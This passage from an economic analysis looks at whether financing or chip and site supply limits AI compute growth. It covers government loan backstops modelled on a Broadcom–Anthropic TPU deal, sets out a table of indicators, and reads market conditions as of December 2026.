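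A government could give a local developer the kind of backstop that Broadcom gave Anthropic. On the terms of the TPU deal, the chips for 100 MW would cost about $3.5 billion, and a backstop covering the same share as Broadcom's would expose the government to a loss of up to $2.9 billion. The government would pay nothing unless the developer defaulted. The backstop would help the developer get chips, but while chips and sites are scarce, most of those chips would otherwise have gone to another buyer.

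If financing becomes the limit, the same guarantee would add to the world's capacity, because suppliers would have chips and sites that no one could otherwise afford, and the new credit would let buyers put them to use.

### Figures that would show the limit shifting

These figures would show money starting to replace supply as the limit:

| Figure | Late 2026 | Sign that money is becoming the limit |
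|---|---|---|
| Labs' quarterly revenue growth | 47% at Anthropic, about zero at OpenAI since September | Below 19% at both for several quarters |
| Interest on lab debt without a backstop | 8.5% | Several points higher, or no lenders |
| Share of chip debt without a backstop | 13% in Anthropic's TPU deal | Close to zero |
| Reason for cuts in hyperscaler investment | Late deliveries to Microsoft | A need to save cash |
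| Outside money raised by five hyperscalers | $255 billion by early June | Less than in the year before, while cash flow is negative |

The rows can change for other reasons, so it helps to compare rents with suppliers' unsold stock. If supply is the limit, rents are high and suppliers are sold out. If financing is the limit but demand is strong, rents stay high while chips and powered sites go unsold. If demand is the limit, rents are low and chips go unsold even to companies with plenty of cash.

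In December 2026 rents were high, memory was sold out and powered sites were scarce, which suggests that supply was limiting growth. The Nvidia servers reported as unsold that autumn could be an early sign of weak financing or demand, but some may only have lacked a powered site. OpenAI's share sale, planned for 2027, should help show whether financing is a limit. If investors fund its expansion while its revenue is flat, financing is unlikely to limit the largest labs before 2029. If they refuse, OpenAI will have to reduce its plans, and other developers will be able to get some of the capacity it had reserved.
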